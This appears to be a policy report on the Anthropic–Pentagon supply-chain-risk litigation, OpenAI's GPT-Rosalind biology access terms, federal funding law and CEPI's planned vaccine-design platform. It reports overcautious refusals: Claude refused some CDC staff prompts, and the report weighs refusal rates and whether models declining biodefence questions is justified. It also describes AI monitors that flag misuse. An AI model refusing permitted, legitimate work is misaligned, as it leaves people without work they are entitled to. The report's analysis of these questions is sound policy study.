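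On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and no decision had been reported by 20 November.

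### How far the exclusion reaches into a contractor's work

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have made every military supplier choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for unrelated work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this, and Lin held it unlawful. A section 3252 designation is far narrower. It covers information technology that goes into national security systems, but not equipment that a contractor buys incidentally.

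The FASCSA designation, which remains in force, lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its prime contracts and subcontracts. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Lawyers differ slightly on what contractors should do now. According to Mondaq, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude or certify its removal until a Pentagon contracting officer gives specific written direction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement anyway. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its Anthropic-related activities, so many contractors have probably received instructions.

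Suppose a company designs antibodies under a Pentagon contract and tests a vaccine for BARDA, and its scientists use Claude to write analysis code for both projects. If the Pentagon tells the company to remove Claude, it must do so in the antibody work but may keep using Claude for BARDA. In practice the same people and code may serve both projects, so the company may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether.

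An exclusion from defence contracts could also cost the company civilian work. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) allows an exclusion to spread to civilian agencies after an interagency review, and the health department could then be covered. The exclusion could also reach a university laboratory that does no weapons work, if NIH orders countermeasure research from it through the Pentagon's contracting offices.

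### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that many other Pentagon vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model-makers, unlike Anthropic, accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His rival had just won business at his company's expense, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

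A developer that accepts "any lawful use" may be permitting officials to ask for anything lawful without promising that the model will answer. If an officer asks how long a particular pathogen survives in the air and the model declines, the developer has breached a contract that requires the model to perform every lawful task, but not one that only grants permission. Two companies that accept "any lawful use" could therefore owe the Pentagon quite different things, depending on the clauses about performance and filters.

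Anthropic kept two bans in its contract terms but had little technical control over Claude Gov. The model's monitoring tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The D.C. Circuit's emphasis on manipulation therefore fits a little awkwardly, because Anthropic could not enforce the two disputed bans through the model. The majority was concerned with Claude's training, which shapes how it behaves even when nobody at the company is watching.

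### What happened in health agencies and laboratories

In 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon became public, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not say what they had asked. An obvious guess is that they asked about pathogens, since commercial safeguards could easily mistake a public health official's question for an attacker's. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the service to the CDC's mission, and Lin found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

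The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly to justify the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority was probably also referring to it when, according to Steptoe, it relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited. An overcautious safeguard in a public health tool, normally a matter for customer support, thus became evidence for barring its developer from military work. Developers therefore have a strong reason to adapt their safeguards before they sell to specialists.

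Civilian agencies acted on the president's order within days, although the Pentagon had six months to comply. The health department announced that it would disable its enterprise version of Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to work out what depended on the model. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access the next day. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its contract with the FDA.

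The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The agency oversees the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, which all do some biological research. Its instruction was broad enough to have interrupted some of that research, but the effect is unclear because the judgment doesn't name any outbreak investigation, antibody project or pathogen study that stopped, and it doesn't connect Claude with GUIDE, Livermore's antibody programme.

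Lin's injunction came 27 days after the president's order. It allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require the Pentagon to do so. Any laboratory that had already moved to another model would have had to consider both the work of moving back, including repeating its tests, and the chance that a later ruling would cut it off again.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were still working with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, and gave government partners access. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. This might not reassure an agency that relies on a single frontier model, because continued access seemed to depend on which officials were talking to the company at the time.

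### The argument over who decides

The government holds that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. A contractor's executives answer to shareholders and may hold views that voters would reject. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A practical worry is that if Claude declined a task during combat, people could die before anyone found a substitute. A commander also can't easily plan around an unexpected refusal.

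Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but it objected to two uses of Claude. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance because he was concerned that AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

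The reliability argument rests on factual claims that the Pentagon can check, because it tests each model before using it and can compare the results with its needs. Although a developer usually knows more about how its model fails, the customer knows more about the task. An agency that ignores a supplier's warning about reliability takes a foolish risk, but it is arguably entitled to do so if the law allows.

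The surveillance argument is harder for the government to answer, because a use may be called lawful even if elected legislators never approved it. When Congress has not considered a new capability, government lawyers initially decide whether existing law permits it, sometimes in secret. But a company that sets its own policy where Congress has not acted is also unelected, and it can change that policy whenever it likes. It would be better for Congress to settle the question by legislating than to leave it to either side.

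One complaint in Michael's memorandum deserves more sympathy than the rest. He said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to one of their bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an exception that officials must request by phone is of limited use in an emergency, because the company might not answer in time.

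Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and Lin's ruling leaves the department free to do so. The government has not claimed in these cases that it can rewrite the company's terms. They disagree about whether the government may also bar other contractors from using the company's product in their work for it. The D.C. Circuit says it may, if the secretary reasonably finds a security risk and has no less intrusive way to reduce it. That power puts pressure on a developer with many customers who also sell to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use", even without a law that requires it.

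### When a threat assessment needs an answer the model would refuse

Neither side argued much about biology, where the principles lead to different conclusions. A defence laboratory might want to know whether an enemy could alter a virus so that a stockpiled drug no longer worked. Its analysts would ask which changes might cause resistance, how much skill an attacker would need and whether existing tests would detect the altered virus. A safeguard designed for the public should block at least some of these questions, because an attacker could ask the same ones.

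The government's claim to decide is stronger in biodefence than in surveillance. Congress has made it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, but has exempted protective work and genuine research. The laboratory also has information that the developer lacks, such as intelligence about the enemy's programme and the contents of the stockpile. A refusal might keep the government from finding a weakness that it could have fixed by ordering a second drug.

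Whether work is lawful depends on its purpose, however, and outsiders may find a secret programme's purpose hard to judge. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would work. Government lawyers had disagreed over whether the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, allowed the project. A developer that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have had to accept whichever view prevailed.

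Anthropic's argument about reliability is weaker for threat assessment than for autonomous weapons. If Claude wrongly predicts that a mutation defeats a drug, scientists can check the prediction in the laboratory before anyone acts on it, though they may waste some money and time. It would be more serious if Claude wrongly predicted that a threat was harmless, because scientists might then not test it. The developer should tell the laboratory how often the model makes each kind of error, but the risk of error is hardly a reason to refuse the work.

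The developer's best argument is that other people might get the answers. A file describing how to defeat a drug is dangerous whoever commissioned it, and a security clearance is not a perfect safeguard. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although an expert review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. A developer could reasonably refuse to answer questions about defeating drugs on its public service but agree to answer them on an isolated government system with named users and a complete log.

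In threat assessment, the developer and the government usually want the same result but disagree about the risk of getting it, so they can agree in writing which questions the model will answer, for whom, on which computers, and who may approve something new within an hour. If the developer isn't cleared to see the logs, the government can keep them and an independent official can check them for misuse. Anthropic's two bans left little room for this kind of arrangement, because it objected to the uses themselves.

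Some developers would still decline, and the laboratory would then have to use another company's model or train its own. If the government designated the first developer a supply-chain risk, the laboratory would still not have its answer, and it could no longer use that developer's model for harmless work that supports the assessment, such as reading papers and writing code.

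## What happens when the developer sets the terms of access?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because each wanted to set the terms. OpenAI sets nearly all the terms for GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences. It decides which laboratories and agencies may use the model and for what purposes, and it gives some of them free access. An agency that accepts can start using the model without running a competitive procurement, but it takes on duties to OpenAI and has little recourse if the company withdraws access.

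### What OpenAI is restricting

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for a few customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that more than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI.

The second version followed in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gave its general model GPT-5.5 extra training on life-science data and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The new model was only slightly better at medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%), but improved more at finding errors in laboratory protocols (53.3% against 44.1%). When designing DNA sequences that bind particular proteins, it beat a simple, freely available method only about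 14% of the time, so a laboratory that mainly wants to design such sequences would do better with the free method.

With the third version, approved customers get answers to more questions from a model that ordinary subscribers already use. OpenAI described this version in *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with no further training. The two differ in what they will answer and who may use them. In a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, up from 1.8% for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

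### The two routes opened in May

*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two routes that OpenAI opened for biodefence users on 29 May. OpenAI sponsors outside developers building defensive tools, such as software for detecting outbreaks or modelling how they spread. It also gives access to selected US and allied government bodies with approved public health or biodefence missions.

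OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers sponsored developers free use of the model through its API. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies can apply from anywhere. They must explain what they will build, how they will prevent misuse and how others will get the results. OpenAI favours projects with a clear plan for sharing. It reviews applications as they arrive and does not give detailed feedback on those it rejects, but unsuccessful teams may revise and reapply.

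It is less clear whether governments pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers access costs, but in its own announcement the company promises sponsorship only to developers. GPT-Rosalind left its preview in September. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) states that published prices would take effect on 5 October and mentions no exemption for government users.

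OpenAI described four early users in detail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help its scientists interpret data and choose better drug candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre that works mainly for the government, plans to connect it to a system for engineering proteins and screening mutant enzymes. CEPI wants to use it to speed up vaccine development, including for the Ebola outbreak then under way. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing it in software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence is likely to do.

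OpenAI presents Livermore, the Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI as government partners, but none is a federal agency. A contractor runs Livermore for the Energy Department, the Applied Physics Laboratory belongs to a private university, and CEPI is an independent foundation. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had briefed the White House and was moving to bring in federal public health agencies. Those agencies face legal limits on accepting free services, and these limits mostly don't apply to the first users.

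OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* restricts approved customers to internal work and forbids them to offer the model to outsiders through a product or service. This rule is in tension with the sponsored route, which exists to produce tools for others. A developer could presumably use GPT-Rosalind to write outbreak software and then distribute the software. But if the software has to query GPT-Rosalind every time a health department uses it, the developer should get OpenAI's written consent first.

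### The June action plan

In June OpenAI put both routes into a wider plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The plan has five parts: access for trusted defenders, faster development of countermeasures, earlier warning, better diagnostics and response, and measurement of benefits and risks. OpenAI promises to support independent evaluations and to publish general findings where this would not help an attacker. The plan sets no budget or deadline and does not say how many institutions OpenAI expects to admit, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has done what it promised.

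OpenAI's other requests to governments include paying for places to test the technology, supporting manufacturing and modernising procurement. The last request is in the company's commercial interest, though agencies have also complained about slow purchasing.

The plan's most specific restriction, in a footnote, bars users from designing, planning or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research as Executive Order 14292 defines it. The federal policy that carries out the order mostly exempts computational work, so the government's rules could allow a federally funded team to plan an experiment on a computer when OpenAI's rules would not. The restriction could affect threat assessment, which the system card lists among the approved government uses. Analysts asking how an enemy might make a virus resist a drug would need to agree with OpenAI on where assessment stops and design begins.

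### The published biology terms, clause by clause

OpenAI publishes contract terms for a related programme, which gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models for biology. The terms, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, add seven clauses to the customer's main agreement with OpenAI.

Under clause 2 of the terms, the customer guarantees that everything in its application is true and promises to report material changes. A false statement, or a failure to keep OpenAI informed, is also a material breach of the main agreement. A laboratory that forgets to report a new project could therefore put its whole OpenAI contract at risk, including the chat accounts its finance office uses.

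Clause 3 limits the customer to the activities in its approved application. These can include developing vaccines and countermeasures, public health work, genomics and biosecurity. A laboratory approved to study influenza vaccines should still ask before it starts work on Ebola, even though both are legitimate.

Clause 4 deals mainly with insiders. The customer attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regularly reviews who has access, and runs background checks where appropriate. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. GSA's clause, by contrast, gives the vendor 72 hours to report an incident to the agency. A defence laboratory might be unable to meet the 24-hour deadline if the details are classified.

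Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. OpenAI does not have to show that the customer did anything wrong. The need to act quickly is a good reason for this power when someone has stolen a login, but protecting "its business" is a much wider ground than preventing misuse.

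Clause 6 requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI for what it owes third parties because someone used the customer's credentials in breach of the terms. The wording is broad enough to include the use of stolen credentials. The clause exempts a government entity that the law prohibits from agreeing to it.

Clause 7 lets OpenAI change the terms by giving reasonable notice, which it can do by posting the new version on the web page. Changes normally take effect at once but not retroactively, and a customer accepts them by continuing to use the programme. An agency's lawyers would need to check the page regularly or ask OpenAI to email them any changes.

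### How the conditions for GPT-Rosalind differ

GPT-Rosalind customers sign different terms. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form required successful applicants to accept separate terms for the research beta. No public copy of those terms has been found, so it is unknown whether they include the 24-hour deadline, the same indemnity or the exemption for government bodies. OpenAI's other documents do establish several differences.

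For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI did not use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models. Instead, it relied mainly on vetting customers. It also relied on the model's remaining refusals, monitoring for abuse and extra contractual duties. Monitoring can lead OpenAI to restrict or revoke access, but perhaps only after the user has read the answer.

OpenAI considers whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use, sound governance and control over its users. It runs business and compliance checks on non-government applicants. The customer then chooses which of its staff may use the model and gives them no more access than they need. Government bodies have a separate route. For GPT-Rosalind-6, it covers only approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. According to Infobae, customers must have a qualified person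 review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers and analysing data, and uses the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier work and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. An organisation approved for Discovery has to pass another review to get access to Research. Neither tier is available through Amazon Bedrock, so an agency that normally buys its AI through Amazon would need a direct arrangement with OpenAI.

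The table compares both sets of conditions with an ordinary federal purchase under GSA's clause.

| | Biology access terms | GPT-Rosalind | Federal purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes most of the duties | Customer, to OpenAI | Customer, to OpenAI | Vendor, to the agency |
| Permitted uses | Those in the approved application | Those OpenAI approved, for internal work only | Those in the order, subject to any vendor limits that survive |
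| Reporting incidents | Customer tells OpenAI within 24 hours | Deadline not public | Vendor tells the agency within 72 hours |
| Who can stop the service | OpenAI, at its sole discretion | OpenAI can narrow or revoke access | Agency, at any time |
| Changing the terms | OpenAI, by notice or posting | Not public | Normally both sides, in writing |
| Customer's remedy | Whatever the main agreement allows | Not public | A claim under federal contract law |
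| Developer's remedy | Suspension, legal action and, from most customers, an indemnity | Revocation; the rest is not public | A claim for payment or damages |

Under the standard federal terms for commercial products, a vendor must keep working during a contract dispute with the agency. A free user has no such protection and no fees to recover. The general services agreement OpenAI published in 2025 does at least give customers ownership of the model's output.

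An agency can improve its position by buying GPT-Rosalind through a GSA contract. GSA's clause should then prevail over conflicting terms, possibly including OpenAI's right to change its terms by posting a web page. The clause's training ban would also be firmer than OpenAI's stated default of not training on enterprise customers' data.

### May a federal agency accept a free model?

The Antideficiency Act forbids US officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. It also forbids them to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies involving human life or property. Lawmakers feared that people would work for nothing and then demand payment that Congress would feel obliged to provide. In 1913 the Attorney General concluded that the ban does not cover someone who agrees in advance to work without pay, and government lawyers have followed that distinction since. They call such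 services "gratuitous" and ask for the agreement in writing.

An agency offered free access to GPT-Rosalind should get a signed statement that OpenAI will not charge for that access later. Because the model now has a price, the statement should also include the date the free access ends. Otherwise, a scientist who began during the free preview could keep sending requests and run up a bill that nobody had authority to approve.

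The emergency exception would help only briefly. It excludes the government's ongoing, regular functions unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. An agency might rely on it in the first weeks of an Ebola outbreak, but probably not for reading clinic reports all year.

Agencies also may not enlarge their budgets with outside gifts unless a statute allows it. The health and energy secretaries both have authority to accept gifts. It isn't obvious whether a free login is a service or a gift, so a careful lawyer would satisfy both sets of rules. The lawyer would also ask whether the agency is about to run a competition in which OpenAI might bid.

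### Why agencies cannot promise to cover any loss

Open-ended indemnities raise a different problem under the same Act. Suppose a thief uses a public health official's login to get help with an attack, and the victims win $300 million from OpenAI. An ordinary customer that accepted clause 6 could owe the whole sum. A federal agency that accepted it would have promised an unknown amount of money that Congress had not appropriated. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, has long treated such promises as violations of the Act unless a statute permits them.

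Officials often accept unlimited indemnities by clicking a button, but doing so can still violate the Antideficiency Act. In 2012 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an official with authority to make contracts violates the Act by agreeing to online terms that contain such indemnities, while one without that authority does not bind the government. A standard purchasing clause now makes these indemnities unenforceable against federal agencies when they appear in a vendor's licence or terms of service.

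The exemption in OpenAI's clause 6 reflects these rules, but it might not help everyone who does government work. A state university would have to check its own state's law. Livermore would have to find out whether the contractor that runs it counts as a government entity. If CEPI or Fourth Eon signed the biology terms, it would probably owe the full indemnity.

Public Law 85-804 lets certain agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in work for national defence, and the Army used it in 1998 to protect the manufacturer of its anthrax vaccine. A developer worried about lawsuits over a biodefence model could ask for similar protection, though it would normally need a contract first.

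### What other developers offer

OpenAI had tried selective access before GPT-Rosalind. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program lets selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics from its ordinary models, though OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

Anthropic sells Claude for Life Sciences, which heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* describes as a comparable product. When Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, it said it could adjust them for vetted users with beneficial purposes. It has already adapted Claude for the CDC, but the Pentagon's exclusion of the company currently makes it a difficult supplier for a defence laboratory.

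Google DeepMind's offer is closer to a set of scientific tools. Since November 2024 it has let researchers at non-commercial organisations, including government bodies, apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. DeepMind grants the weights at its sole discretion. In December 2025 it announced that all seventeen of the Energy Department's national laboratories would get early access to its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses.

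Pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* adds Amazon, NVIDIA and Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs to the list of competitors. They mainly target drug companies, though a countermeasure developer could also be a customer. None appears to have announced a public programme like Rosalind Biodefense, but they may have private arrangements with agencies. A government could reasonably ask them to match OpenAI's offer before it settles on one model.

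### Should OpenAI choose who gets access?

A developer can move quickly. The World Health Organization declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency on 17 May, and twelve days later OpenAI announced it was extending access to CEPI for work that included the outbreak. BARDA had asked industry about AI-designed filovirus drugs on 18 May but is not known to have followed up with a solicitation. This comparison overstates OpenAI's achievement, because giving access to a model is far easier than funding a drug, and no vaccine result from CEPI's use of the model has been reported. Still, a team that can start work in an outbreak's first month has a real advantage over one waiting for a contract.

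Vetting also lets a developer keep strict safeguards for the public without imposing them on specialists. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?* retells a TIME article in which James Diggans, a vice-president of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, discusses chatbots that refuse to say which mutations make COVID-19 more transmissible. He finds the refusals frustrating but thinks they are right. A vetted service can answer him while still refusing people who haven't been vetted, and OpenAI could cut off access if he or a colleague misused it.

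This protection is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI approves organisations and mostly leaves them to choose their own users. A dishonest scientist at a respected laboratory could pass every check. OpenAI sets requirements to address insider risk, but it has to trust customers to carry them out. It also has a financial interest in approving customers, although one disaster traced to a customer would cost it far more than the subscription was worth.

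Some critics object to a company making the choice at all. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares it in the same article to letting companies decide how much toxic waste may go into drinking water. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, sees a role for the federal government.

But the government is poorly prepared to take over. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, before staffing cuts depleted its expertise. Buntz notes that about a week before OpenAI opened its two routes, President Trump postponed an order creating a federal review of the most powerful models. OpenAI was therefore filling a gap the government had left.

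The government could still take over checking who uses biological models, leaving the developer to secure the model and watch for abuse. The FBI already runs similar checks on the people who handle the most dangerous pathogens in US laboratories. Government checks would address Leahy's objection better than asking OpenAI to consult more widely, because officials answer to Congress for bad decisions.

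The selection process is also hard to examine. OpenAI publishes its general principles but not how it weighs them, how many applicants it rejects or why. Two university laboratories with similar safeguards could get different decisions and never learn the reason. OpenAI could fairly object that publishing a detailed scoring guide would help an impostor write a convincing application, but that does not justify withholding the number of applications and the average wait. The company could also let a rejected laboratory appeal to someone outside the company without revealing the guide.

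Free access can also make an agency dependent on one supplier. Staff learn the model's quirks, write code around it and check their results against its earlier answers. If the price rises or the service is interrupted, switching will cost much more than it would have at the start. OpenAI has kept the 5.5 model available alongside GPT-Rosalind-6, so customers don't have to change models for now. An agency can protect itself further by running its own set of test questions on a rival model every few months.

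The lack of competition is the objection an agency can do most to address. A company that offers its model for free does not have to beat anyone on price or quality, and its rivals generally have no federal contract award to protest. When the free period ends, officials may say that only OpenAI can meet their needs, because they built their systems around its model. They will be most tempted to do this where money is short. The president's 2027 budget request would cut ASPR by $356 million, though it would spare countermeasure work. Free use is a sensible way to find out whether a model helps. An agency that wants to keep using the model should set an end date for the free period at the start and invite other developers to compete before it pays.

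## When do public funders restrict or withhold the AI they pay for?

OpenAI can refuse a laboratory access to GPT-Rosalind because it owns the model. A public funder that pays someone else to build a model can restrict access only if it arranges that power in advance, and doing so can conflict with its aim that the public benefit from the money. To manage this conflict, the vaccine coalition CEPI intends to offer a new AI platform to researchers worldwide, with stricter checks on those who want the riskier tools. It can also refuse to fund an AI project until the developer adds safeguards. The main US policy on dangerous research does not restrict most purely computational work, and proposals to go further are still recommendations.

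### What CEPI plans to build

CEPI wants its Pandemic Preparedness Engine to help researchers develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new viral threat, a target the G7 has endorsed. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes the Engine's launch at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hatchett runs CEPI, which leads the project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub.

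The design begins with data from every stage of vaccine work, including virus genomes, models of how outbreaks spread, animal and human trials, safety reports and submissions to regulators. AI tools will use these data to assess whether a virus could cause a pandemic, propose antigens (the parts of a virus that a vaccine shows to the immune system) and simulate ways of making the vaccine. An agentic system, which can plan and carry out a series of steps, will select tools and combine their results. Researchers will connect through regional computing hubs, which CEPI calls AI factories. Wahome says in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* that the first training data will come from hundreds of studies of high-risk viral families, such as coronaviruses, filoviruses and arenaviruses, which include Lassa.

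Thomsen and Hatchett expect the Engine to shorten development from months to days, but only the design stage could become that fast. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, but manufacturing and trials took most of the following year. CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* cites SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine licensed in June 2022, as the first authorised vaccine developed using AI. SKYCovione's designers relied mainly on physics-based protein software that predates today's generative models, so the vaccine is better evidence for computational design in general than for the Engine.

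Very little of the Engine exists so far. Carter and Olsen, who both work on the project for CEPI, wrote in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* after a March 2026 workshop that technical development was "just beginning".

| Part | What it should do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and design tools | Predict a virus's behaviour and propose vaccines | Early development |
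| Regional computing hubs | Give researchers access without their own supercomputer | CEPI is working with governments to set them up |
| Tiered access | Match the checks on a user to the risk of the tool | Principle chosen; governance still under development |
| Misuse study with RAND | Identify ways to abuse the Engine and rank the defences | Launched |
| Monitoring agent | Watch activity and flag possible misuse | Planned; details likely to change |
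| Risk form for AI projects that CEPI funds | Decide what safeguards a project needs | Issued in February 2026 |

To help CEPI decide which protections to build first, RAND, a US research institute, is working out how somebody might misuse the Engine. Starting early is sensible because it is easier to leave a dangerous function out than to remove it once scientists depend on it. RAND's European arm and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have already catalogued misuse scenarios for eight types of biological tool. These include vaccine design tools, because a tool that finds a virus's weak points can also show how to protect those points.

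It is less certain that the Engine will have a monitoring agent. Wahome writes that an autonomous "biosecurity agent" will monitor activity in real time, while Carter and Olsen say only that one "could" oversee the system. Monitoring would also be unusually hard because nearly everyone who uses the Engine will be asking about dangerous viruses, whereas a request about Ebola might stand out on a general biology service. The agent would have to judge what the user wants to do with the virus, and it would need a human supervisor who can quickly reverse a mistaken refusal during an outbreak.

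### What users would have to prove

Carter and Olsen describe tiered access, under which users of higher-risk tools and data will face stricter verification. Carter also co-wrote NTI's framework for managed access, which sets out possible checks at four levels of risk. CEPI may choose different checks, but the framework is the best available guide to what it intends.

| Risk of the tool | Example | To use it through an API | To receive the full model |
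|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, untested in the laboratory | No check | Email or phone check, and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Email or phone check, and an affiliation | Also firmer proof of identity, and evidence of belonging to the scientific community |
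| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data on variants | Firmer proof of identity, and evidence of belonging to the scientific community | Also documents for a specific project that needs the tool |

A user with API access faces the checks for one level lower, because the host can still monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place. For firmer proof of identity, the host could ask for a video call or a government identity card. To verify a specific project, the host could check a grant document and phone a colleague of the user who knows the plans. Anyone who receives a full model at level 3 or 4 would have to agree not to share it.

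A tool moves up the scale if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it performs well across many organisms. These are also signs of a good scientific tool, so the strictest checks will often apply to the models researchers most want.

CEPI will use the same tiers to protect patients' records, companies' secrets and data under international sharing agreements. That saves CEPI from running several vetting systems, but a laboratory it turns away may assume that CEPI considered it a security risk when the real obstacle was a drug company's licence. CEPI could avoid this confusion by stating the reason for each refusal.

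### What CEPI's vaccine agreements oblige developers to do

CEPI's policy is that the vaccines it funds should go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, regardless of their ability to pay. CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) explains that every investment agreement contains access obligations, but the terms vary with the project, the partner and CEPI's bargaining power.

CEPI seeks the right to require developers to produce doses for people at risk in poorer countries no later than for others at similar risk. A developer may also have to keep a stockpile of experimental doses, increase production in an outbreak or transfer its technology to another manufacturer. CEPI's *Enabling equitable access* lists "affordable and sustainable pricing" and access to data among the basic elements of a vaccine agreement. During the Bundibugyo outbreak, CEPI (2026) called for vaccine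 proposals and said it was working with partners to make doses affordable and supply sufficient.

CEPI's original policy left ownership of inventions with the developer. In return, CEPI could use the patents it needed to continue the work, including those that predated its funding, and would receive a share of any profits. A review published by CEPI (2025) found that CEPI's terms on benefit sharing and rolling safety stock (a reserve that the manufacturer keeps replenished) fitted its policy well.

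CEPI can bring in another producer under what it now calls continuity rights, generally only if a developer breaks the access terms, or cannot or will not carry on. The medical charity MSF (2019) criticised an earlier form of these rights, the "public health license", because few events would trigger it. A manufacturer that is merely slow or expensive might keep its exclusive position. MSF also objected to CEPI's December 2018 policy revision, which followed complaints from industry. According to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*, the charity said the new version no longer guaranteed an affordable price.

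CEPI defends flexible terms as a way to attract companies that would refuse rigid ones. Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic partly supports both sides. CEPI's investments secured a right of first refusal over hundreds of millions of doses for COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, which shipped almost two billion doses to 146 countries. But CEPI concedes that COVAX could not overcome unequal access.

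A committee of CEPI's board oversees the policy. In the 2025 review, CEPI staff agreed that turnover had affected the committee's ability to meet regularly. CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) allows the committee to act for the board within delegated limits, which would be useful in an outbreak if its members can meet at short notice.

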